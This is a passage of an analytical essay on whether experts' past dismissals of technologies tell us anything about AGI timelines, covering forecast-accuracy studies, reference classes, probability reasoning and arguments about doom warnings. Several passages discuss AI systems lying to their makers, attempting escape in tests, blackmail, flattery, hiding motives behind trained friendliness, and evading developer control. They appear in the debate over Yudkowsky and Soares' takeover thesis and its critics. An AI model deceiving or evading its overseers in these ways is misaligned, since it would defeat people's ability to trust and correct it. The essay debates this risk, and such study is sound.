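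Even a careful count would leave a wide margin of error. If ten out of 100 dismissals proved wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. We would still learn far more about the rate from that count than we can from the cases of Rutherford, Fermi and Wright.

### What the retrospective studies measured

Researchers have graded large sets of old technology forecasts, though not usually dismissals. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" By their average ratings, about 45% of the forecasts were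 accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered the charitable reading that they meant only that most items had a good chance, but rejected it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener gave these roughly even odds, within a factor of five either way, so they must have rated everything on the main list above about 83%. If so, two prominent forecasters were badly overconfident that technologies would arrive, the opposite of Rutherford's mistake.

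Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts by when the predicted event happened. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38% of the forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of the longer-range forecasts did. A forecast succeeded only if the event came within 30% of the predicted interval, so a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 needed the event to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the technology arrived in 1995, the forecast counted as a failure, so the 14% does not mean that the other 86% of technologies never arrived.

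Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This is some evidence against the idea that forecasters generally expect technology to take longer than it does. But it applies to people who, unlike Rutherford, thought a technology was coming and named a date.

The military forecasts look much better. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology would exist by 2020 in at least a tested, working form, and gave partial credit where a forecast was partly right. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Lenient grading may explain some of this success, since a technology counted if any developed country had it, even as an experiment. Kott and Perconti also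 removed qualifications from the forecasts, so "it is possible, if research goes well" became a prediction that the technology would be available.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a further study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them, on subjects from population to energy. Of the 128 about technology, 37% succeeded under the same 30% rule. Among the methods with a reasonable number of cases, polling experts did worst, with about one forecast in six succeeding. Nearly all of these forecasts came from a 1964 exercise in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, questioned 82 authorities in various fields. A confident dismissal would have been justified in one case. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*,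 recalls that one of the 82 predicted control over gravity, and that the RAND researchers were surprised that the other experts did not reject the idea outright.

### Why forecasts of arrival leave the question open

Success rates that run from 14% to 76% might seem to settle how far to trust experts, at least within a broad range. But nearly all of these forecasts are predictions that something *will* happen. Albright's results show what is missing:

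| What the forecasters expected | Arrived by 2000 | Did not arrive by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| The technology will arrive | about 45 | about 55 |
| The technology will not arrive | not counted | not counted |

The error rate of dismissals depends entirely on the bottom row. If Kahn and Wiener had also listed 100 things that would *not* exist by 2000, two of them might have existed by then, or sixty, and the top row is compatible with either number.

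One could try to estimate how often dismissals are wrong from how often predictions of success are wrong. Forecasters who expected 90 or more successes out of 100 and got 45 were too ready to say yes, so they probably had good reason on the rare occasions when they said no. That suggests a low error rate only for dismissals by people like Kahn and Wiener. Enthusiasts wrote many of the books about the future, and their record may tell us little about how often skeptics like Rutherford and Newcomb were wrong.

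Kott and Perconti acknowledged that they had not measured how often forecasters failed to predict technologies that did appear, and called this a profound limitation shared by most of the literature. Even that measurement would differ slightly from the rate of mistaken dismissals, because most forecasters who miss a technology never mention it. Their list of 81 predictions includes a handful of negative ones, such as that laser weapons would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft and that battlefield networks would be unable to distribute images. It also includes a prediction that high-power lasers on aircraft would be able to destroy other aircraft, so the forecasters disagreed about airborne lasers. The negative predictions are far too few to give an error rate, and Kott and Perconti did not calculate one.

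Two small studies come closer to measuring how often such dismissals are wrong. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters expected nine developments to occur and another nine not to occur. Thirty years later, five of the 18 predictions had proved wrong. We don't know how many of those five were negative predictions, so the error rate for the nine negative predictions could be anywhere from 0 to 56%.

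*A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) revisited a 1987 poll in which fifty licensed professionals judged whether and when 31 developments would happen in the treatment of people with impaired thinking or memory. They were right about whether a development would happen about 80% of the time, and their errors leaned significantly toward predicting developments that never happened. This is the best evidence here on the direction of experts' errors, and it counts against the argument from past dismissals. But it is a single poll about therapy, which has no obvious bearing on reactors or AI.

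Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed most of these studies and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1983 was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000. This is a negative prediction made well before the outcome, but nobody can score it without deciding what "large" and "significant" mean. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were or had reason to fear that anyone would check. There is also usually no simple rival method to compare them with, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser noted that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with believers listing successes and doubters listing failures.

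He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political experts came closest to a sound design. Tetlock gave his experts a fixed set of answers that covered every possible outcome, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. An expert who thought something would not happen had to say so, and Tetlock scored that forecast like any other. The same method applied to technology would fill in the bottom row of the table. But Tetlock's questions were about politics and economics, and when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

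### Sudden progress and surprised experts

Another approach is to measure how often technology jumps ahead of its past trend, rather than look at what experts said. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but the researchers had chosen trends that looked likely to have them, so they called their figures a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in general.

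*A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this selection effect. Its author took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about sudden jumps. The author judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big discontinuity. The figure fell to 8% on the assumption that only a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. The judgments were quick and personal, and the author suspected that an interest in jumps had led to some false positives. Still, the method was a real improvement because the cases were listed before they were judged for discontinuities.

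Experts sometimes foresee a jump in a trend, as some of the physicists who built the bomb did, and sometimes dismiss a technology that then arrives by steady steps, so counting jumps is not the same as counting experts' mistakes. Kokotajlo suggested asking how many of AI Impacts' jumps had surprised people at the time, since this sample, though not random, is less biased than the famous cases. It would be better still to look up what experts were saying about each of the 50 technologies on the Wikipedia list ten years before that technology appeared. Even this would show only how often experts dismiss technologies that succeed. To find out how often their dismissals are wrong, a researcher would also need a matching list of ideas that failed.

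### Which past cases are comparable?

Even with a complete record of dismissals, we would have to decide which ones resemble today's doubts about AI. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and the evidence does not by itself show which one to use.

Suppose that of 1,000 recorded dismissals, 800 were of ideas that contradicted well-established physics, such as perpetual motion machines, and one of those dismissals proved wrong. Another 150 were of ideas that broke no known law but that nobody knew how to carry out, and 15 of those dismissals proved wrong. The last 50 were of ideas on which large, well-funded teams were already making measurable progress, and 20 of those dismissals proved wrong. Overall, 3.6% of the dismissals were wrong, but the rate was about 0.1% for ideas that contradicted physics, 10% for ideas without a method and 40% for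 ideas already making progress. In this invented example, two people could accept the same record and still give error rates that differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on which group they used.

A technology can also change class as work on it advances. Atomic power was an idea without a method in 1933, but by the summer of 1939 several teams were working on it as an engineering problem. Likewise, a dismissal of AGI from 2026 may belong in a different class from one made in the 1970s, even if the wording is identical, because AI systems can now do more. Skeptics who think current methods will not lead to AGI would reply that progress on those methods is not progress toward AGI.

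A natural example shows that something is possible, but not that engineers will manage it within thirty years. Bears and ground squirrels hibernate, yet human hibernation was among the worst-rated forecasts in *The Year 2000*. This weakens a popular reason for classing doubts about AGI with doubts about flight, which is that minds, like birds, already existed in nature.

In the studies of real forecasts, accuracy also varied by subject. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, against fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or attack information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protective equipment. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why from their data.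 Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because steady improvements in capability and cost were already visible in 1967. If predictions that a computing technology will arrive come true unusually often, dismissing such a technology may be riskier than dismissing a new weapon. This modestly supports Yudkowsky and Russell, and the support comes from studies of forecasts rather than selected cases like the Wright brothers.

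Careful people working from overlapping data have estimated the rate of sudden jumps in technology at anywhere from 8% to 42%, mostly because they disagreed about what AI was an example of. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study noted that the 32% figure applied only to trends that had already passed two rounds of screening. Using the overlap between AI Impacts' cases and the 50 technologies from Wikipedia, the same commenter got about 42%. That figure might be right if AI counts as a broad field like robotics, where a jump anywhere in the field is enough, but it would be much lower for a narrow technology. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from about 10% and raises it to 30% based on what was known about AI in particular, but acknowledges that the adjustment followed no principled method.

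Simply choosing the closest class doesn't help either, because narrower classes have fewer cases. Dismissals of computing technologies by computer scientists resemble today's doubts more than dismissals of airplanes do, and the scored forecasts about AI itself are closer still. But if only five past dismissals were comparable and two of them had failed, the observed failure rate would be 40%, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 12% to 77%. Someone who counted failed alarms instead, a habit of argument that Scott Alexander has criticized, would start from a different class altogether. There may be no closely similar past cases for the dismissals that matter most, those of machines that match people at nearly everything.

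## Could anything count against the argument?

Critics call the argument from past dismissals unfalsifiable when the person making it is ready with a reply that saves it whatever happens. If most experts doubt that AGI is near, the reply is that experts always doubt shortly before a breakthrough. If progress slows for a year, it is the calm before the jump. If a date that enthusiasts named passes without AGI, the reply is "not yet". Any of these replies might be right on a given occasion.

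The philosopher Karl Popper famously proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "AGI will never arrive" passes this test, since the arrival of AGI would refute it. "AGI will arrive someday" fails, because AGI could still arrive however long people have waited. This is an odd result, since each claim is just the denial of the other. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton objects that the criterion oversimplifies how evidence supports a theory. It is also a poor test of the argument from past dismissals, because no single event strictly contradicts the claim that skeptics are *probably* wrong.

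### If doubt is a good sign, agreement is a bad one

Probability theory has a version of the test that works for such claims, and Yudkowsky himself explained it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). If seeing some piece of evidence would raise your estimate, then not seeing it must lower your estimate, and the two changes must cancel out once you weight each by how likely it is:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

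Here P(H | E) is the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how the courts reasoned. They inferred guilt if the accused had led a wicked life, and also if she had led a good one, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. At least one of these inferences has to be wrong.

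Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within twenty years and thinks it 80% likely that most experts will turn out to be skeptical. On learning that most are, this person raises the estimate to 35%, because experts also doubted flight and fission. Multiplying 35% by the 80% chance of skepticism accounts for 28 of the original 30 percentage points. The other two must come from the 20% chance that most experts are not skeptical, so the estimate in that case has to be 2 divided by 20, or 10%.

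Anyone who treats expert doubt as weak evidence that AGI is close must therefore treat the absence of doubt as strong evidence that it is not. If researchers came to agree that AGI was close, this person would have to cut their estimate of its probability by two thirds. The figures also imply that experts would be skeptical in 93% of cases where AGI arrives within twenty years and 74% of cases where it does not, and nobody has the historical data to support that gap.

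Few people seem likely to accept the 10%, and recent events test whether they would. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* that experts grew more skeptical of early dates during 2025, and that in early 2026 many suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Someone who had counted the earlier doubts as a sign that AGI was near should have taken the new predictions as a sign that it was further off. Someone who counts both the doubts and the alarm as evidence that AGI is near is reasoning like Spee's courts.

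Ord avoids this problem because he treats an expert's denial as evidence against a technology. If skepticism lowers his estimate from 30% to 25%, its absence should raise it to 50%, so he can consistently take expert alarm very seriously. Yudkowsky's position in 2017 was also consistent. He thought expert doubt should hardly move the estimate in either direction, and he equally distrusted confident predictions that AGI was near. But in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (2025), part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares mention that some researchers have become more worried, shortly before urging people to act soon. If that worry is even slight evidence, the earlier lack of worry was slight evidence the other way.

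Clarke's first law is worse, because its two halves together imply that a technology is likely to work whether a distinguished scientist calls it possible or impossible. That is coherent only if the technology was likely to work before the scientist spoke, which most proposed inventions are not.

The same rule applies to delay. Suppose that in 2017 someone gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly at five points a year, a 30% chance of arriving later, and a 20% chance of never arriving. Nine years without AGI rule out 45 of the 100 points. Of the 55 that remain, five belong to the tenth year, so the chance of AGI in that year is now 9%, and the chance that it never arrives has risen from 20% to 36%. A person can fairly say "not yet" as long as they accept that each year without AGI makes "never" more likely. Yudkowsky accepts something like this, since he wrote in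 2017 that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, would be a sign that AGI will take longer.

The 2025 post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* complains that believers in early AGI keep kicking the can down the road. One poor example it gives is the estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus, which moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. Forecasters *should* move their dates back when they see slower progress than they expected. A better example is the prediction Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code by September. Afterwards he said that this was true within Anthropic and several other companies, and when pressed, that it was true on many teams but not everywhere. AI does now write most of the code at the leading labs, but Amodei narrowed the claim only after the deadline had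 passed.

### What "no fire alarm" rules out

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* predicts that there will be many signs before AGI arrives but none that everyone agrees on, which might seem to protect the argument from any test. He cites a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. People hide their worry while they check whether others are worried, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm ends this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

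His claim would be wrong if nearly everyone came to accept some result as proof that AGI was ten, five or two years away, and felt free to act on it. He leaves open almost everything short of that, including a flood of unsettling papers, another AI winter, or no visible sign until a secret project succeeds. He even allows for a general panic, provided that it comes about by coincidence and through terrible reasoning. This exception is too broad, because his defenders could call the reasoning behind any panic terrible.

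The claim got a good test in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the announcement as a huge surprise, even after a year of dramatic results in mathematics. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, publicly warned in response that superintelligence was coming soon and that humans might lose control of it (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Yudkowsky had named this achievement in advance as a dangerous threshold. Snider (2026) agrees that AGI is close, but argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that the proof should not make anyone more afraid. Snider considers it lucky for safety that superhuman research ability arrived before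 AI could act independently across the real world.

So one of the clearest signs yet did not produce agreement, as Yudkowsky predicted. His correct prediction is a reason not to wait for a consensus before preparing, but it is no evidence that AGI is near, because people would also keep disagreeing about the signs if AGI were fifty years away.

He also made a riskier guess, that people might find it acceptable to say AGI was perhaps ten years off only when the signs were blatant, very soon before the end. In 2023, according to figures Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Metaculus forecasters already expected the first general AI in about ten years. If AGI has still not arrived by the late 2030s, that guess will look poor.

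The newer version of the claim is more cautious. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the same online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the title question with "Maybe", which rules out nothing. They are more confident that experts will never agree on what any single observation means, because developers have a motive to play down alarming results. They recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction as a collective shrug.

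### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known recent accusation of unfalsifiability, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), attacks a different argument, the case for catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating labor, and they expect AI to become very powerful, so they do not dispute the idea that experts underestimate technology.

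The book's central thesis is that AI systems built with today's training methods will end up with alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone in pursuit of them. Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask only that a theory about current methods predict something about current systems. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, they write, "then it is functionally unfalsifiable".

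Barnett and colleagues object in particular to how the book treats friendly behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The critics reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They also compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, because the two did not foresee language models or how easily developers could make them behave well, yet have since maintained that their theory fitted these facts all along.

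Their own essay does not fully support the charge that the theory is untestable. They also argue that the theory "would most naturally predict" that we would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do, and that the bad behavior Yudkowsky and Soares list in the book's online appendix, such as blackmail and flattery, fits human motives better than alien ones. If they are right, the theory is testable and the evidence counts against it, which is a more serious criticism than calling it untestable.

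S.K. answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, mainly arguing that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying and we should expect it to behave well now whatever its motives. S.K. also points to behavior that looks alien, such as the chatbot GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, and argues that human motives would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defended arguments from logic, saying that if people can already work out how a capable system might deceive its trainers, that is reason for concern even if today's systems can't do it.

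S.K.'s main reply is sound, but it limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can use as evidence. If weak models are equally likely to behave well whether or not the theory is true, Yudkowsky and Soares can't cite those models' bad behavior as support. If the bad behavior does support the theory, its absence must count against the theory, at least slightly. They should then become less worried if bad behavior grows rarer as models become more capable, unless they can show that the models are hiding it.

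Most of this dispute has no bearing on the argument from past dismissals, which does not depend on what AI systems want, but the cookie example still applies. Just as the cookies could contain poison, a skeptic's doubts could be as mistaken as Rutherford's were when he called atomic power "moonshine". Concluding that they probably are mistaken requires information about how often such doubts prove wrong.

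### Advice about testimony

People who use the argument from past dismissals can reply that it is advice about how far to trust experts who confidently dismiss a technology, not a theory of AI. A judge who warns that eyewitnesses are unreliable about faces in the dark predicts nothing about a particular suspect, but the warning can be tested against past identifications. Similarly, a proper count of confident dismissals would refute the argument if it showed that experts seldom dismiss technologies that are close and usually dismiss those that are far off. This reply shows that the argument is testable in principle. It also limits the conclusion, because an expert's unreliability is no reason to believe the opposite of what the expert says.

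A claim that is hard to test now may still be true. Szilard's failures with beryllium and indium did not show that a chain reaction was impossible. But he counted them as evidence against the idea, and even tried to withdraw his patent. Given what he knew, he was right to lose confidence.

The fault lies in being very confident about a claim that nobody can test yet. Someone who gives an untestable catastrophe a 5% chance is admitting ignorance, and the stakes may still justify action. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, write that we *know* smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that people who can rule things out ten years ahead should easily be able to do so two years ahead. By the same standard, people who are sure that everyone will die should be able to make confident short-term predictions.

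Defenders answer that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A physicist can't say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but can be practically certain that it will decay within an hour. That is true, but the physicist knows the half-life from measurements of enormous numbers of other atoms. Nobody has watched other civilizations build superintelligence, so confidence about this outcome has to come from theory, and people gain reason to trust a theory when its predictions about earlier events prove correct.

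### Skeptics who change the test

Skeptics can protect their views in the same way. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recounts that less than a week after the news of the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told him that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has ever come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Very few mathematicians have come up with one either, so the test is very demanding. It would still have been fair if the researcher had named it before the proof, but naming it afterwards looks like a way to avoid learning anything from the result.

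Yudkowsky offers skeptics a partial defense. We are unsure how much intelligence any task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty we most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but mainly that a machine could win at chess without any general ability. After that, a skeptic could reasonably stop using chess as a test of general intelligence.

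The rule about evidence limits how often a skeptic can drop a test after a machine passes it. If success at chess is no evidence that AGI is closer, then failure at chess was no evidence that it was far away, and anyone who argued from that failure before 1997 has to give up that argument too. A person who has dropped five or six tests in a row this way should also start to suspect that the next one will go the same way. Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that leading researchers had in effect promised to believe in AGI only when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when they found an AI's conversation truly impressive. The first and last of these may not happen until AGI already exists.

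The claim that AI will never "really" understand anything is even harder to test. If the skeptic can name something that a system without understanding could not do, the claim becomes an ordinary prediction. If no behavior would count as evidence of understanding, the claim may be interesting as a view about minds, but it implies nothing about what AI will be able to do. A system that lacked real understanding in this sense could still prove theorems, run a company or cause a disaster.

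Risk skeptics have their own version of this problem. The commenter who defended arguments from logic complained that critics demand empirical evidence of dangerous behavior, then dismiss it as artificial when researchers produce it in the laboratory. Some laboratory scenarios are contrived, but a skeptic who treats peaceful behavior as reassuring, as Barnett and colleagues do, has to say what kind of hostile behavior would be worrying.

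### A date, a criterion and a probability

One of the panelists Yudkowsky questioned in 2017 made a nearly complete forecast, with a date and a criterion but no probability. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60% on Winograd schemas, and the panelist felt "quite confident" that none would reach 80 or 90% within two years. Within months researchers had reported about 70%, so anyone could see that the forecast still held but looked less secure. A program's success within the two years would have counted heavily against the panelist if they had said 95% instead of "quite confident", but only slightly if they had said 60%.

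Häggström's own forecast about the Riemann hypothesis was less precise. At a seminar in September 2025, he was asked whether a human or an AI would solve it. He picked AI, and added that if anything happened in the near term, AI would be involved. A proof in 2026 by humans alone would have shown him wrong, but he gave no probability, and "near term" has no clear end.

Supporters of the argument from past dismissals could make it just as testable. They might take all the statements AI researchers publish in 2027 saying that no system will do some named task by 2030, and predict that at least a third will prove wrong. A capability skeptic might predict 5%. If there were 60 such statements, the supporters would expect at least 20 to be wrong and the skeptic about three, and both sides could see who was closer without waiting for AGI. The test would cover only claims about the next few years,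 so both sides should also say beforehand how much the result would change their view of AGI.

Danger is harder to bet on, because nobody can collect after a catastrophe. Two people commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay discussed a bet that avoids this by paying one side in advance. The skeptic, who thought early upheaval very unlikely, would give the believer $1,000 immediately. At the end of 2034 the believer would repay twice that sum, adjusted for the growth of world stock markets, unless AI had by then killed everyone or made money irrelevant. The skeptic put the chance of not being repaid for ordinary reasons at 25%. On that estimate, the skeptic should expect to gain if the chance of upheaval is below a third, and the believer should expect to gain if it is above a half. But the believer wins whether AI brings extinction or limitless wealth, so the bet tests only how soon AI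 will transform the world. A bet about danger would have to be settled by a lesser event that both sides had agreed in advance would be informative, such as an AI system evading its developers' control for a month.

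## Does the same reasoning count against confident warnings of catastrophe?

Skeptics of AI risk also argue from history that because people have often predicted disasters that did not come, the warnings about AI are probably wrong too. This argument has the same form as the argument from past dismissals, but it uses failed warnings instead of failed denials. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and cites a 1964 magazine article announcing that the world had entered an age of famine. Pitcher's *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) and The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) made much the same point within six weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026.

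### Mueller's list

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives a longer list of catastrophe warnings than most. It starts after World War I, when Britain's prime minister and many others said the next war would wipe out European civilization. After World War II, H. G. Wells announced that the end of everything we call life was close, the American ambassador Joseph Grew called a war with the Soviet Union certain, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected wars to keep getting worse. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war. Mueller says alarmists later turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and that as these threats subsided they were left with AI.

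Morgenthau is a strong example, about as strong as Bohr on nuclear energy. He spoke publicly, within his own field, and on the basis of a theory that the international system was too unstable to last. The rest of the list is more mixed. Grew and Toynbee predicted wars, not the end of humanity. The prime minister was wrong about the survival of civilization, but the next war did come and killed tens of millions of people, so he was hardly wrong to be alarmed. And Mueller, like Ord and Yudkowsky, went looking for errors of one kind, so his list has the same selection effect as theirs and is equally weak evidence of how often such predictions fail.

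Mueller also complains that today's alarmists are "more cagey" than Morgenthau. If they give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and humanity survives, they can claim to have been 90 percent right. He is correct that one such forecast can hardly be proved wrong. An alarmist would give survival a 90% chance and a skeptic perhaps 99.9%, so survival favors the skeptic by a ratio of only 1.11. But this is equally true of Fermi's ten percent, and it is no reason to prefer people who claim certainty. The remedy is to score many such forecasts together. If people had given thirty unrelated catastrophes a 10% chance each and none had happened, the probability of that result on their own figures would be about 4%, which would suggest that their estimates were too high.

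### Doomsday on Friday the 13th

The fear of overpopulation produced a doomsday prediction with an exact date, which has just passed. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

Models of animal populations usually assume that growth slows as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate. More people then means better technology and faster growth, so they let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, N:

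dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

Under ordinary exponential growth, N gets very large but is finite at every date. Under this equation it becomes infinite at a definite time, t₀:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit put t₀ at late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and k at 0.99. With k so close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves.

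The curve matched past population figures to within about 7% on average, and it stayed accurate for decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date, the real population was above the curve. But the annual growth rate had been falling since the late 1960s, and the curve soon rose far above the real population. For late 2016 it gives about 18 billion people, when there were about 7.5 billion. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to this slowdown, and suggests that AI might restart the old pattern, because money could then buy more researchers without population growth.

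It is less clear than the title suggests that this was a failed prediction of doom. According to the subtitle, the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has in the past two thousand years. An infinite population is impossible, so the calculation works best as a demonstration that growth would have to change. The authors joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", and they proposed a control mechanism called the "peoplo-stat" to keep the average family to just over two children. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek and notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error spanned eleven years, so nobody could have meant the exact day seriously.

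Two weeks after the paper appeared, a magazine ran the story under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (Science News, 1960). The headline left out the paper's condition, just as reports in New Zealand left out Rutherford's "with our present knowledge". Anyone who excuses Rutherford because he qualified his statement should excuse von Foerster too, though neither excuse is complete. Von Foerster and colleagues also wrote, without a condition in that sentence, that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and they had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. Their mistake was to expect a pattern that had held for two thousand years to hold for another sixty-six. That is a good reason to distrust warnings that extend a trend, but it has little bearing on warnings with some other basis.

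### Coffee, Rutherford and three ways to read them

In 2024 Alexander wrote about a version of the mirror argument that he named the "coffeepocalypse". A social media thread had described how people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, and concluded that fears of AI would also prove unfounded. Alexander usually answers such arguments by pointing out that people have also worried about things that then happened, and he was puzzled that this surprised anyone.

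He tried to find a principle that would rescue the argument. The first, that technologies seldom go wrong, does not cover overpopulation and global cooling, which people who argue this way also cite but which are not technologies. The second, that the world never ends, does not cover them either, because those fears were about mass death rather than extinction, and mass death has happened often enough, in the Black Death, World War II and AIDS. Neither principle explains the coffee example. He parodied the argument with the reasoning that a person wrongly believed halibut are not fish, so AI is a kind of fish. He added that the coffee example itself fails, because kings had worried that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and coffeehouses did help bring about revolutions in England and France.

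Alexander then asked whether he ever reasoned this way himself, and remembered that he had liked Russell's story about Rutherford. Put uncharitably, its argument is that people were wrong to call one thing impossible, so they may also be wrong about superintelligence. He tested both stories under three interpretations.

As an existence proof, each story shows that a confident person can be mistaken. Alexander thought this achieved very little. If you doubt that you will win the lottery, meeting a winner won't change your mind. An existence proof refutes only people who claim to be completely certain, and few do. The lottery comparison is slightly unfair to Russell, because everybody knows the odds of a lottery but nobody knows how reliable experts are about new technology, so we learn something from a first failure. But Alexander is right that an existence proof supports only a little humility.

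Alexander also objects to using the stories as reminders of similar cases, because there are many opposite cases too. The Rutherford story may remind a reader of other failed denials, but many things that experts called impossible, such as perpetual motion machines, really were impossible. The coffee story may bring to mind the panics over marijuana and violent video games, but people worried too little about tobacco, leaded gasoline, the opioid OxyContin and the tensions that led to World War I. To use the reminders properly, someone would have to show that failed denials outnumber sound ones, or that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers. Alexander put the chances of anyone doing that somewhere between "not yet" and "never". Appeals to bias have the same problem, since for every human tendency to worry too much, one can name a tendency to ignore danger.

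On Alexander's last reading, each story is one piece of ordinary evidence, and the speaker expects us to combine it with other evidence. He compared it to arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. Suppose a hundred things matter as much as tanks. If someone picked one at random and Russia was ahead in it, that would be slight evidence for a Russian victory. If the speaker had searched for a Russian advantage, we would learn only that Russia leads in at least one of the hundred, which we could have guessed. The person with the coffee story had searched for an example in the same way. Alexander doubted that even a fairly chosen example would be worth much, because plenty of other evidence bears more directly on whether a particular thing is dangerous.

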